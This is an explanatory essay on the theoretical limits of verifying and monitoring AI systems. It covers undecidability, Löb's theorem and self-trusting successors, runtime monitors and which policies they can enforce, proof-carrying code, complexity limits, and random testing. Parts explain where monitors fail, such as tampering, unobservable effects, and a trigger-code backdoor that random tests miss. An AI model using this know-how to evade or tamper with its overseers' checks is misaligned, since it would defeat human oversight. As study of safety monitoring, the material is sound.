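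This proof also starts from the halting problem. For any Turing machine T, one can write a statement that describes a complete record of its run, as a grid with a row for each moment and a column for each square of the tape. The statement requires that the first row show the starting position, that each later row follow from the one before by T's table, and that T halt in some row. If T halts after 1,000 steps, a grid with about 1,000 rows fits this description, but if T never halts, no finite grid does. The negation of the statement is therefore true of all finite structures if and only if T never halts. Checking larger and larger structures will eventually turn up a counterexample if one exists, but otherwise the search never ends.

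Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single fixed system is still decidable. The theorem matters to someone who wants a guarantee for every size at once, such as a company that sells heating controllers for buildings with any number of rooms. Even for that company, the theorem only rules out a procedure that works for every design. The proof about the heating program still covers a building of any size, because it applies to each room separately.

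Gumbau Mezquita answers that a self-rewriting AI may produce configurations its designers never examined, so a guarantee for one configuration is not enough.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

In Gumbau Mezquita's model, a rule Φ turns the code of each version of a program into the code of the next. What the next version computes may depend only on what the current one computes, not on how its code is written. The main theorem is that, for certain rules, no procedure can decide for every program whether the change preserves its status, meaning that a safe program stays safe or an unsafe one stays unsafe. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which applies because keeping the same status under Φ is a property of what a program computes, and the conditions on Φ ensure that some programs have this property and others lack it.

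Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that no algorithm can take a program known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe, but that doesn't follow. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it finishes on every input, and Φ produces a program that runs forever on every input except 0. The next version is always unsafe, so an algorithm can answer "unsafe" every time and be right. The theorem still holds in this example, but only because it is hard to tell whether the current version is safe.

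The conclusion also holds for other rules. Suppose the next version ignores its input, takes the current version's answer to input 0, treats it as the code number of a Turing machine, and runs that machine on a blank tape. A program that answers every input with the number t always finishes, so it is safe. Its successor is safe if and only if machine t halts, and no procedure can decide that for every t. As with HaltHarm, safety is undecidable here because the outcome depends on an arbitrary computation with no time limit.

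Gumbau Mezquita also claims that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. The following counterexample meets all the conditions of the theorem. A program is safe if it always finishes and never answers 100, and each modification adds 1 to all its answers. A program that always answers 99 is safe now but becomes unsafe after one modification. A program that always answers 200 will later answer 201, then 202, and so on, so it stays safe forever even though it never stops changing.

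The paper's discussion of practical methods is more moderate than its theorems. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the result does not apply if engineers limit self-modification to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though the system then can't improve as much. Engineers can also make the system halt after each change and wait for a new check, which takes time.

### Chains of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI check the first, and a third check the second, only moves the problem. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches can inspect only part of that system's behaviour, so it can miss a violation. A supervisor strong enough to see everything is itself a general AI that modifies itself, so nobody can certify that it will go on working. The same applies to its supervisor, and every finite chain has an unchecked AI at the top.

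The first half of this argument leaves out the fact that a checker can read the code. The proof about the heating program covers infinitely many sequences of readings, yet a simple checker can verify it in a moment. The second half depends on the assumption that the supervisors rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita gives a reason why a supervisor might need to represent any computation, but no reason why it should change its own code.

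A chain of supervisors can end in a small, fixed program that checks proofs, which people need to examine only once. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement as proof-carrying code. The AI has to attach a proof of safety to each action, and a fast verifier checks the proof. The AI then cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too long, which is the usual limitation of a sound checker. The argument about supervisors rules out only a supervisor that judges every possible AI correctly, including AIs like itself.

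### Judges with an oracle

Computability theory does contain a chain of judges that works, but each judge needs an oracle, a device that nobody can build. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem can decide whether an ordinary program R would ever call HarmHumans on any input. It first alters R so that R halts when, and only when, it reaches HarmHumans. It then writes a program that runs the altered R on the first input for one step, on the first two inputs for two steps each, on the first three for three steps each, and so on, and that halts if any of these runs halts. Finally, it queries the oracle once about whether this program halts. The answer is yes if R would call HarmHumans on some input, and no otherwise.

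The same machine cannot answer every question about ordinary programs. For example, it cannot decide whether a program finishes on every input, because that is as hard as the halting problem for machines with a halting oracle. Solving that problem requires a stronger oracle, and by the usual diagonal argument, no machine with the stronger oracle can decide halting for all machines that have it. This produces an endless series of levels, in which a judge at each level can decide halting for all machines at lower levels, but not for those at its own level or above.

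Every computer that anyone knows how to build is on the lowest level of this hierarchy, since a universal Turing machine could carry out its program step by step. Greater speed or intelligence doesn't move a machine up. In this respect, a superintelligent program is no harder to judge than a simple one, and no better at judging all other programs.

### Löb's theorem

A judge on the same level as the system it judges also has difficulty when it relies on proofs. Suppose two machines reason from the same axioms, and the first must show that it can rely on whatever the second proves. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 is an obstacle to showing this.

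Let F be a set of axioms and rules of proof that is rich enough for arithmetic, and write □S for "F proves S". If F is reliable, then □S → S, meaning "if F proves S, then S is true", holds for every statement S. Löb's theorem says that F can prove this only for those statements S that it proves anyway:

if F proves (□S → S), then F proves S.

*An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (LaVictoire, 2015) illustrates this with the statement 2 + 2 = 5. Since F can refute it, "F does not prove that 2 + 2 = 5" is equivalent to "if F proves that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5". If F could prove the first, it could prove the second, and by Löb's theorem it would prove that 2 + 2 = 5. A consistent F therefore can't prove that it will never prove 2 + 2 = 5, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

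The proof uses a statement L that refers to itself: "If F proves L, then S." Assume that F proves □S → S. F can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that F proves L. F can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L.
2. L says that S follows from this, so F proves S.
3. By the assumption, S is therefore true.
4. So if F proves L, then S. But that is exactly what L says, so this argument is a proof of L.
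5. Since F now has a proof of L, step 2 gives a proof of S.

### Trusting a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) noted in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* that Löb's theorem creates a difficulty for machines that build other machines. The difficulty arises when an agent that acts only if F proves that the action serves its goal considers building a successor with the same goal and the same rule. They call agents that approve of such successors "tiling" agents, because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

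The agent can't examine each of the successor's future actions, because the successor will face situations the agent hasn't foreseen. It therefore needs a general argument: the successor will act only if F proves that the action is good, and whatever F proves is true, so the action will be good. But the agent reasons in F, and by Löb's theorem F cannot prove that whatever it proves is true, unless F is inconsistent. So the agent finds no proof that it should build a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

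An agent can trust a successor that reasons from weaker axioms. Let F₁ be the formal system F with the added axiom that whatever F proves is true, let F₂ be F₁ with the added axiom that whatever F₁ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses F₁₀ can approve a successor that uses F₉, which can approve one that uses F₈. After ten generations the successor uses F and has no extra axiom to justify an eleventh.

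The problem arises only when the agent has to trust its successor's proofs in general. If the successor is the heating program, the agent can prove from the program's code that the target stays between 15 and 25, without knowing whether F is reliable. This also works for a successor that is much better at finding proofs, if all its actions pass through a simple part the agent can check.

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* draws a far broader conclusion. She describes an AI that must show its more powerful successor will always act well, and infers from Löb's theorem that no containment method can be foolproof. But Löb's theorem only rules out a proof in F that all of F's proofs can be trusted. F may still be able to prove that a certain machine will never open a certain valve. People can also use stronger axioms than the machine they are checking uses, just as the agent with F₁₀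 can vouch for one with F₉.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that doesn't require proof may avoid the difficulty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. To use this, an agent needs a sensible way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted, including statements about its own beliefs.

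*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that does this. The paper compares the program's beliefs to prices on a stock market. A share in a statement is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70 per cent. The program revises its prices day by day so that, roughly speaking, no trader who computes reasonably fast and risks only a limited sum can make unlimited profits. If the prices ignored a simple pattern among the statements that turn out to be true, such a trader could exploit that pattern forever.

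The program can also handle statements about its own prices. One example is a share in the statement "Today the price of this share is below 50 cents." If the price were clearly below 50 cents, the statement would be true and the share would be worth a dollar, so traders would buy. If the price were clearly above 50 cents, the share would be worthless, so they would sell. Over many days, the prices of such shares settle very close to 50 cents. Reflective oracles deal in much the same way with programs that contradict forecasts about themselves.

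In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant and colleagues report that such programs "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". This removes part of the obstacle, because such a reasoner can rely on its later beliefs without proving that they will be right. But its confidence in those beliefs does not yet show that it would approve of what a successor does with them. LessWrong's reference page *Tiling Agents* lists a later essay titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

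Demski and colleagues offer some first results, which they call mathematical sketches, for agents that maximise expected utility. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action you would have wanted to commit to before you knew what situation you would be in. An agent that chooses in advance what to do in every situation has no reason to rewrite itself, as long as its success depends only on its outward behaviour. They find this unsatisfying because such an agent makes a single decision and so never has to trust a later one.

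An agent that decides separately in each situation has to trust its later decisions, and it may have good reason not to. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again, knowing that it is the second round. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red in the other round, red is the better choice in this one, so it can end up with $5. It would gain by rewriting itself to press green. Demski and colleagues prove that the agent has no incentive to rewrite itself if cases like this never arise, but they admit that this condition comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

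## Can a system be restrained while it runs, without being predicted?

A timer that switches a program off after a million steps will stop any program, although no procedure can decide which programs would have ended by themselves. The timer works without this prediction, but it also cuts off programs that would have finished one step later.

Other forbidden steps can be stopped in the same way. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will overwrite the part of a disk that a computer needs to start. But a monitor that checks each write just before it happens can prevent the overwrite. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) uses this example to show that monitors can enforce undecidable policies by waiting until a program is about to break them. Similarly, a monitor could stop HaltHarm, the program in Alfonseca and colleagues'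 proof, just before it called HarmHumans, and would never have to intervene if T ran forever.

The monitor still has to predict one step ahead, because it must know the program's next step before that step takes effect. This is far easier than predicting a whole run, and Hamlen and colleagues assume that the monitor can do it for any input the program might read next.

### Monitors that halt a program

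In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out what a monitor can achieve if it can only halt the program. He represents each run as a trace, the finite or infinite sequence of steps the program takes. The monitor receives each step just before the program takes it, then either allows it or halts the program. Its decision can depend on the trace so far, but not on what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

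One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. The monitor needs only two states, "not read" and "read". Here is an invented run in which the file is secret.

| Next step | Monitor's state | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| send a greeting | not read | allow |
| read the secret file | not read | allow, and change state to "read" |
| add two numbers | read | allow |
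| send a message | read | halt the program |

The same two-state monitor works on a ten-line program and on one that nobody could predict. Legg proved that a general predictor must be about as complex as the sequences it learns, but a monitor's size depends on the policy it enforces, so a very simple A can restrain a very complex B.

The monitor would have halted the program even if the last message had only been "finished". The policy is therefore stricter than "do not reveal the secret", and Schneider explains why no monitor can enforce the looser rule exactly. Suppose the secret is 7 and the program sends a 7. The message reveals nothing if the program sends a 7 whatever the secret is, but it reveals the secret if the program always sends the secret. The trace is the same in both cases, so a monitor that protects the secret must also block some harmless messages.

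Policies that a monitor can enforce are easy to combine. If two monitors watch the same program and either can halt it, the program can continue only while it obeys both policies.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish between safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good happens in the end. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, define them as follows:

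- A policy is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right.
- A policy is a liveness property if every finite run has some continuation that satisfies it.

"No sending after reading" is a safety property, because once the program has sent a message after reading, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a liveness property, because any finite run can be made to satisfy it by adding a confirmation at the end.

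Schneider proved that a monitor which can only halt programs can enforce only safety properties, because halting a program can't make it take a required step. Suppose a program under the payment policy has paid but not yet confirmed. If the monitor halts it now, the confirmation will never come. If the monitor waits, the program may run forever without confirming, and the monitor can never detect this.

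A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Nobody waits more than 1,000 steps for service" is violated at a definite moment, and a monitor can enforce it by halting the program at step 1,000. Halting obeys the policy but doesn't achieve its purpose, since the customer still gets no service. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds" is also a safety property, but Schneider points out that no monitor can enforce it by halting the program, because the clock keeps running.

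Hamlen and colleagues add that halting a program may itself break the policy. If the policy is that the program must never stop, as it might be for software that controls a hospital ventilator, a monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce it. An off switch therefore makes a system safe only if turning the system off is safe.

### Monitors that hold actions back

A monitor can do more if it can delay actions or carry them out on the program's behalf. Ligatti and colleagues call such a monitor an edit automaton. To enforce the payment policy, it holds back each payment but reports to the program that it went through. If the program then confirms, the monitor releases the payment and the confirmation together. Otherwise, the payment never leaves the computer. Databases use a similar method to ensure that a transaction happens completely or not at all.

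Ligatti and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce any policy that meets three conditions by holding actions back. A program must be able to decide whether a finite run satisfies the policy, doing nothing must satisfy it, and an infinite run must satisfy it exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The monitor releases the actions it is holding whenever the run so far satisfies the policy. All safety properties meet the third condition, as do some liveness properties, including the payment policy.

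The method fails for the policy that a program must eventually close every file it opens. Suppose a program opens files 1 and 2, closes and reopens file 1, closes and reopens file 2, and keeps alternating like this forever. It eventually closes a file every time it opens one, so it obeys the policy. But at least one file is always open, so the monitor can never safely release anything and holds back the program's entire run.

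The monitor must also be able to convincingly simulate the result of an action it is holding back. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and waits for the reply. The monitor can't hold back the email to check what the program will do with the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies the same problem for AI agents that send emails, move money and edit files. Ray's monitor is a gate that must decide on each action before it happens and cannot reverse it afterwards. It must never let a violation through or interfere with an agent that obeys the policy. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce only safety properties, and only those for which it can recognise whether the actions so far are acceptable. It therefore can't enforce the payment policy either. If the gate lets a payment through, it can't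 take the money back when no confirmation follows. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with any agent that was about to confirm.

Many useful policies can still be enforced under this restriction. One of Ray's examples is a daily limit on transfers to each recipient. The gate needs only a running total for each recipient and day, and it can block the first transfer that would exceed the limit without any information about the agent's reasons.

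### Changing the program before it runs

People can also alter a program before they run it. Hamlen and colleagues consider a file whose existence should stay secret. A program obeys this policy if it behaves exactly as it would if the file were not there. No monitor can check this as the program runs, because it would have to compare the run with one where the file doesn't exist, and the two runs might take different numbers of steps to do the same thing.

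But it is easy to enforce the policy without knowing whether the program would react to the secret file, by changing the program so that every list of files it receives leaves that file out. The program then can't react to the file, and if it would have ignored the file anyway, it behaves as before.

This method has limits too. Hamlen and colleagues prove that no rewriting procedure can enforce the policy "the program halts on at least one input" if it must also preserve which inputs an obedient program halts on. Suppose such a procedure existed. For any program M, one could answer the undecidable question of whether M halts on any input at all:

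1. Write a program M′ that takes a number i and an input x, and halts only if M halts on x within i steps.
2. Apply the procedure to M′. The result must halt on some pair of i and x, so a search will eventually find one.
3. Run M on that x for i steps. If it halts, the answer is yes.
4. If it doesn't halt, the procedure has changed which inputs M′ halts on. It may do this only if M′ never halts, so M never halts either, and the answer is no.

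### Making the producer supply the proof

Monitoring every step slows a program down. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code as an alternative. The recipient checks the supplier's proof of safety once and can then run the program without a monitor.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, describe an operating system that lets users install their own code in its core. In a small example, the system keeps a tag and a number for each user. The user's code may read both but may change the number only if the tag is not zero. One user writes a program that adds 1 to the number if the tag permits it. From the program's instructions, the system works out what has to be true for the program to be safe:

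if the system's promises hold, then the tag and the number are readable, and if the tag is not zero, the number is writable.

The promises are what the system guarantees when it starts the program, for example that the program receives the correct address for the tag. The user has to prove the whole statement, which is easy here because it follows almost directly from the promises. The system then checks the proof. This check took 1.4 milliseconds.

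A supplier can't get an unsafe program accepted by attaching a proof about a different one, because the recipient works out what must be proved from the program it received. If someone alters the program in transit, the proof will usually fail the recipient's check. If the proof still passes, the altered program is also safe.

Necula and Lee also tested the method on four packet filters, which are short programs that select which network messages an application receives. Their software took about 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help, but only 1 to 3 milliseconds to check one. The checker was about five pages of code. The party with less time and skill can therefore check proofs and leave the other party to find them.

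The filters had between 8 and 47 instructions and no loops. For a program with loops, the proof also needs a statement that remains true on every pass through the loop, such as "the target is between 15 and 25 degrees" for the heating program. Necula and Lee call the difficulty of generating proofs automatically one of the most serious obstacles to wide use of the method.

Demanding a proof of safety means rejecting some safe programs, as Gumbau Mezquita objects, but Necula and Lee's work suggests a partial remedy. If it is hard to prove that a program never writes to a forbidden address, the supplier can insert a check before each write. The proof then only has to show that the check is always there. The program runs more slowly, but nobody has to reject it. This helps only when a simple check can detect the dangerous step.

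The recipient still has to trust two things, according to Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*: the checker and its own safety policy.

### When a monitor has to predict after all

A monitor can enforce a policy only if someone can define the forbidden step in terms of what the monitor observes. This is easy for HarmHumans because the harmful step has a name. Even for "no sending after reading", Schneider warns that the definition of "send" must include every way the system can send a message, and finding them all may require a detailed understanding of the system. Other policies depend on judgement, such as one of Ray's examples, which forbids sending emails that contain personal data to unapproved recipients. Ray's theorem applies to this policy only if the gate always gets a correct answer about whether an email contains such data, but a real classifier makes mistakes.

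The monitor must also be able to prevent the step. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on when people can justifiably rely on AI systems, notes that a safeguard can suppress only events the system controls. Schneider's example is a clock, which a monitor can observe but not stop. He also assumes the program cannot tamper with the monitor, and his theory does not cover whether an agent might have a motive to resist being stopped.

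Monitoring can replace prediction only if the monitor can still act once a violation has become visible. In an example from Hamlen and colleagues, a service lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to the next one. The policy forbids a program from using the resource after this signal. A monitor that waits for a forbidden use will detect it, but by then two programs may be using the resource at once. The monitor's last chance to prevent this is at the signal, when it could stop the service from lending the resource again. To decide correctly at that moment, it would have to determine whether the first program will ever use the resource again, which is undecidable.

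The same problem arises with effects outside the computer, which do not appear in the trace. The heating program's trace shows that it set the target to 25 degrees, but not that this spoiled some medicine in the room. A monitor could prevent the damage by blocking any target above 22 degrees, but only if someone had predicted that the medicine would spoil above that temperature, which is much easier than predicting a complex program. Such a rule is harder to write for a system that gives advice, because the trace contains only text and the harm depends on what people do after reading it.

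## What can limited computing time and a limited number of tests settle?

A real computer has limited memory, which makes it possible in principle to decide whether it will ever halt. Suppose a controller keeps its whole state in 80 bits, enough for ten letters of text, and gets no input after it starts. It has 2^80 possible states, so within 2^80 steps it must either halt or return to an earlier state and start repeating. Running it for 2^80 steps therefore shows whether it ever halts, or ever opens a certain valve.

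At a billion steps a second, that would take about 38 million years. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, have proved some limits of this kind outright. They have derived many others from unproved assumptions, several of which AI showed to be false in October 2026.

### Forecasting a program faster than running it

Suppose A takes the code of any program and a number t, and correctly answers whether that program will output 1 within t steps. A can always do this by running the program. A diagonal argument shows that no A can do it much faster for every program. Let q be a program that contains A and a routine for reconstructing q's own code. It works as follows:

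1. Run A on q's own code, with t set to a billion.
2. If A answers yes, output 0. If A answers no, output 1.

Suppose A needs 900 million steps for this forecast and the rest of q needs 1,000. Then q finishes after 900,001,000 steps, within the one-billion-step limit, and its output contradicts the forecast. A can be right about q only if it takes more than 999,999,000 steps, so that q runs out of time before it can reverse the answer. A correct forecast therefore saves fewer than 1,000 of the billion steps needed to run q to the limit.

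This q defeats only the forecaster it contains. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a stronger result, the time hierarchy theorem. It implies, for example, that some problem can be solved in about n³ steps on inputs of n symbols, but not in about n² steps. For n = 10,000 and a billion steps a second, n³ steps take about 17 minutes and n² steps take a tenth of a second. The program that solves the problem treats its input as the code of another program. It runs that other program on the same input for a limited time and, if the other program answers, gives the opposite answer. Any program that finishes within the limit therefore disagrees with this one on at least one input, its own code, padded with blanks if the input has to be longer.

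Here, unlike in the halting theorem, every A that is too fast fails on the same fixed program B. But each such A is only guaranteed to fail on some inputs, and a fast program could store the answer for any one input.

The theorem needs no unproved assumption, but it is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out shortcuts for particular programs. For example, a program that adds the numbers from 1 to a billion one at a time takes about a billion steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer in a few. The theorem also counts steps rather than seconds. If A's computer is ten times as fast as B's, A can run B's program in a tenth of the time. People monitoring an AI don't have this advantage if the AI already uses their fastest computers.

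### Deciding what a finite machine will do

You can always decide whether a program halts within t steps by running it for t steps. But t can be enormous even when it is short to write down. The number 10^30 has only 31 digits, but a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would need about 32,000 years to count that far. Every extra digit makes the wait ten times as long. The time hierarchy theorem implies that any program that answers the question correctly for all programs and all values of t must sometimes take a time that grows exponentially with the length of the question.

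People who check software often want to know whether any input leads to harm. Even if each run takes only a second, there may be far too many inputs to try. Complexity theorists sort such questions into classes.

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. This is called polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. If someone names an input that makes a program do harm, and runs are short, a single run confirms it.
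- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes.

A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. PSPACE-complete means the same for PSPACE. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE but need not belong to PSPACE itself. Deciding whether a finite machine ever reaches a forbidden state is PSPACE-complete. Simulating the 80-bit controller takes only 80 bits for the current state and about 80 more to count the steps, but the run may take 38 million years. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved even that P and PSPACE are different.

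Gumbau Mezquita uses PSPACE-hardness to answer the proposal that engineers could make AI checkable by making it finite. If P ≠ PSPACE, no checker can be sound, complete and fast for every specification of a fixed finite system, though a checker can avoid this limit by refusing some safe systems. The same assumption does not support Gumbau Mezquita's further claim that some specifications have no checking method that takes less than exponential time. P ≠ PSPACE would rule out polynomial-time methods, but not a method that takes 2^√n steps, which for n = 10,000 is 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000.

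Gumbau Mezquita uses the example of chess, which is finite and therefore decidable, but has about 10^44 positions. Gumbau Mezquita describes the game on an N × N board as PSPACE-complete, which is correct only if a rule keeps games fairly short. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981, without relying on any unproved assumption, that perfect play requires exponential time if there is no such rule. This makes chess an even better example of a hard finite problem than the paper's description implies.

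### Verifying neural networks

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given range makes a neural network's output break a given requirement. Their proof is for networks of units that add up weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

The hardness proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. In 3-SAT you have a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and you want to know whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies all of them. One way to turn this into a network is to write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause above then becomes

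1 − max(0, 1 − (x + y + (1 − z))),

which is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true and 0 if all three are false. A network could also receive inputs between 0 and 1, so each variable needs a second output, x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes every clause output 1 and every second output 0 exists if and only if the clauses have a solution. Anyone who could quickly check such networks could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

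Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved several safety properties of real networks from an experimental system for preventing collisions between aircraft. The system used 45 networks of 300 units each. Every unit is either on or off, so each network has up to 2^300 combinations. The proofs were possible because the software could rule out huge numbers of combinations at once.

Newer tools can prove properties of some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually modest ones, such as that small changes to one particular picture won't change its label. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and there is no formula for "harmful answer" that a tool could check.

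### The hypothesis that AI refuted

Theorists have few ways to prove that a problem takes a long time to solve. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow wrote that the field lacked the tools to prove strong limits without unproven assumptions. He admitted that nobody could be completely confident in some of the stronger assumptions, but thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

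One of the best-known hardness assumptions is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under this hypothesis, there is a fixed c above 0 such that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which would mean only that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time method. A strong version, SETH, covers longer clauses and implies that, as the permitted clause length grows, no method can do much better than trying all 2^n combinations.

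On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted both. Fortnow gives the running time of the new algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, it is at most

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for every c. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published its own refutation, whose core an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. Both companies also produced versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

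The improvement appears extremely slowly as the number of variables grows. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction log log n / √(log n) is 1 for 65,536 variables and still one half for 2^256 variables, a number with 78 digits. The constants delay the improvement further. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every combination until the number of variables and clauses reaches 2^131,071. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a problem of that size. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods people already use for practical 3-SAT problems.

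Two other assumptions were overturned in the same month, as Bill Gasarch describes in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. The first was that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps. An Anthropic model found a method that takes about n^1.9992, which saves about 1 per cent of the work on a list of a million numbers if you ignore constants. The second was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps. That exponent fell to 2.9995.

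### Which limits still stand

P versus NP remained open. In early October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems in mathematics, but Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that none of them brought an answer to P versus NP any closer. A month later he still thought an answer required new techniques that AI would not find on its own.

P ≠ NP also has more evidence behind it than the assumptions that turned out to be false. Gasarch points out that a fast method for 3-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and he finds this more persuasive than the failure of many people to find one. The assumption about three numbers had no comparable support, since a faster method for that problem would speed up perhaps 15 to 20 others.

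A refuted assumption does not make its consequences false. It only removes the argument for them.

| Limit | What the argument relies on | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No one can forecast every program much faster than by running it | Time hierarchy theorem | Proved |
| Deciding whether programs halt within t steps takes exponential time in the number of digits of t | Time hierarchy theorem | Proved |
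| Checking whether finite machines reach a forbidden state takes more than polynomial time | P ≠ PSPACE | Unproved, widely believed |
| Verifying neural networks takes more than polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Unproved, widely believed |
| 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps | Exponential Time Hypothesis | False |
| Finding k people who all know each other, in a group of n, takes roughly n^k steps | Exponential Time Hypothesis | No longer supported, may be true |
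| Counting the edits that turn one text of n letters into another takes about n² steps | SETH | No longer supported, may be true |

OpenAI's release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems for which even an approximate solution is hard to find. The proof supports a group of results that had assumed the conjecture. One of them concerns placing cameras at as few junctions as possible so that every street has a camera on at least one end. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number of cameras. Theorists had shown that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a substantially better ratio if the conjecture is true and P ≠ NP. Given the proof, that result now depends only on P ≠ NP.

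The new algorithm also does little for problems other than 3-SAT. Fortnow notes that the best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take about 2^n steps for n cities, because translating the problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The same difficulty arises with neural networks. Each network in the aircraft system has 300 units but about 13,000 weights, so translating one into 3-SAT would probably take many thousands of variables to replace 300 on-or-off choices.

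Gasarch suggests weaker assumptions to replace the refuted ones, such as that for some c between 0 and 1, no method solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. He jokes that AI may refute his replacement for the three-number problem too. An argument that a safety check is infeasible should therefore name the assumption behind it, and P ≠ NP is a much safer choice than a claim about exact running times. Some limits on monitoring rely on cryptographic assumptions instead. Sarah Ball and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under certain assumptions of this kind, there are models for which no filter with much less computing power than the model can reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

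### What 3,000 tests without a failure establish

People who cannot check every case can test a random sample. If a system has a probability p of failing on a randomly chosen task, its chance of passing 3,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^3000. This is about 5 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent, and less when p is higher. So if the system passes all 3,000 tests, statisticians say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. In general, n tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n at the same confidence level. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent.

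The calculation is the same for a thermostat as for an AI that nobody understands. The tester must be able to recognise a failure, but doesn't need to predict what B will do or be as complex as B.

Testing is much weaker when failures have to be extremely rare. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million tasks would take about 3 million tests without a failure. A failure rate limit of 0.1 per cent still allows a million failures a day in a system that handles a billion requests a day.

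The tests must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 tests consist of 30 tasks, each in 100 slightly different wordings, and the system always treats all wordings of a task alike. The tester then has only 30 independent results, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent.

The limit also holds only if later use resembles the tests. If 2 per cent of real requests are of a kind not tested, the system could fail on all of them, and the limit on its overall failure rate would rise to about 2.1 per cent. An attacker can make later use differ far more from the tests. Suppose a program misbehaves only when it receives a certain 40-bit code. A random 40-bit input has about a one in a trillion chance of matching the code, so 3,000 random tests will almost certainly miss the failure, but an attacker who knows the code can trigger it every time.

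Gumbau Mezquita proves a theorem about this weakness in systems that change. The first version of a program passes test 0 and fails every other test, the second passes only tests 0 and 1, and so on. If the tester starts with test 0 and adds the next test for each new version, every version passes all the tests it is given and would fail the next one. The same construction defeats any checker that looks only at behaviour in a finite set of cases and approves whenever it finds nothing wrong there.

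The trick works because the program's designer knows which cases the checker will use. If the checker draws 3,000 cases at random from real use after the program is finished, a program that fails often will almost certainly fail at least one of them. The theorem also doesn't apply to a checker that reads the code.

In practice, testing takes time. Gumbau Mezquita notes that a system that keeps running while it modifies itself always has a period when its newest version acts without approval. If the system changes every hour and the tests take a day, the results apply to a version that is 24 changes old.

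### Systems that can tell a test from real use

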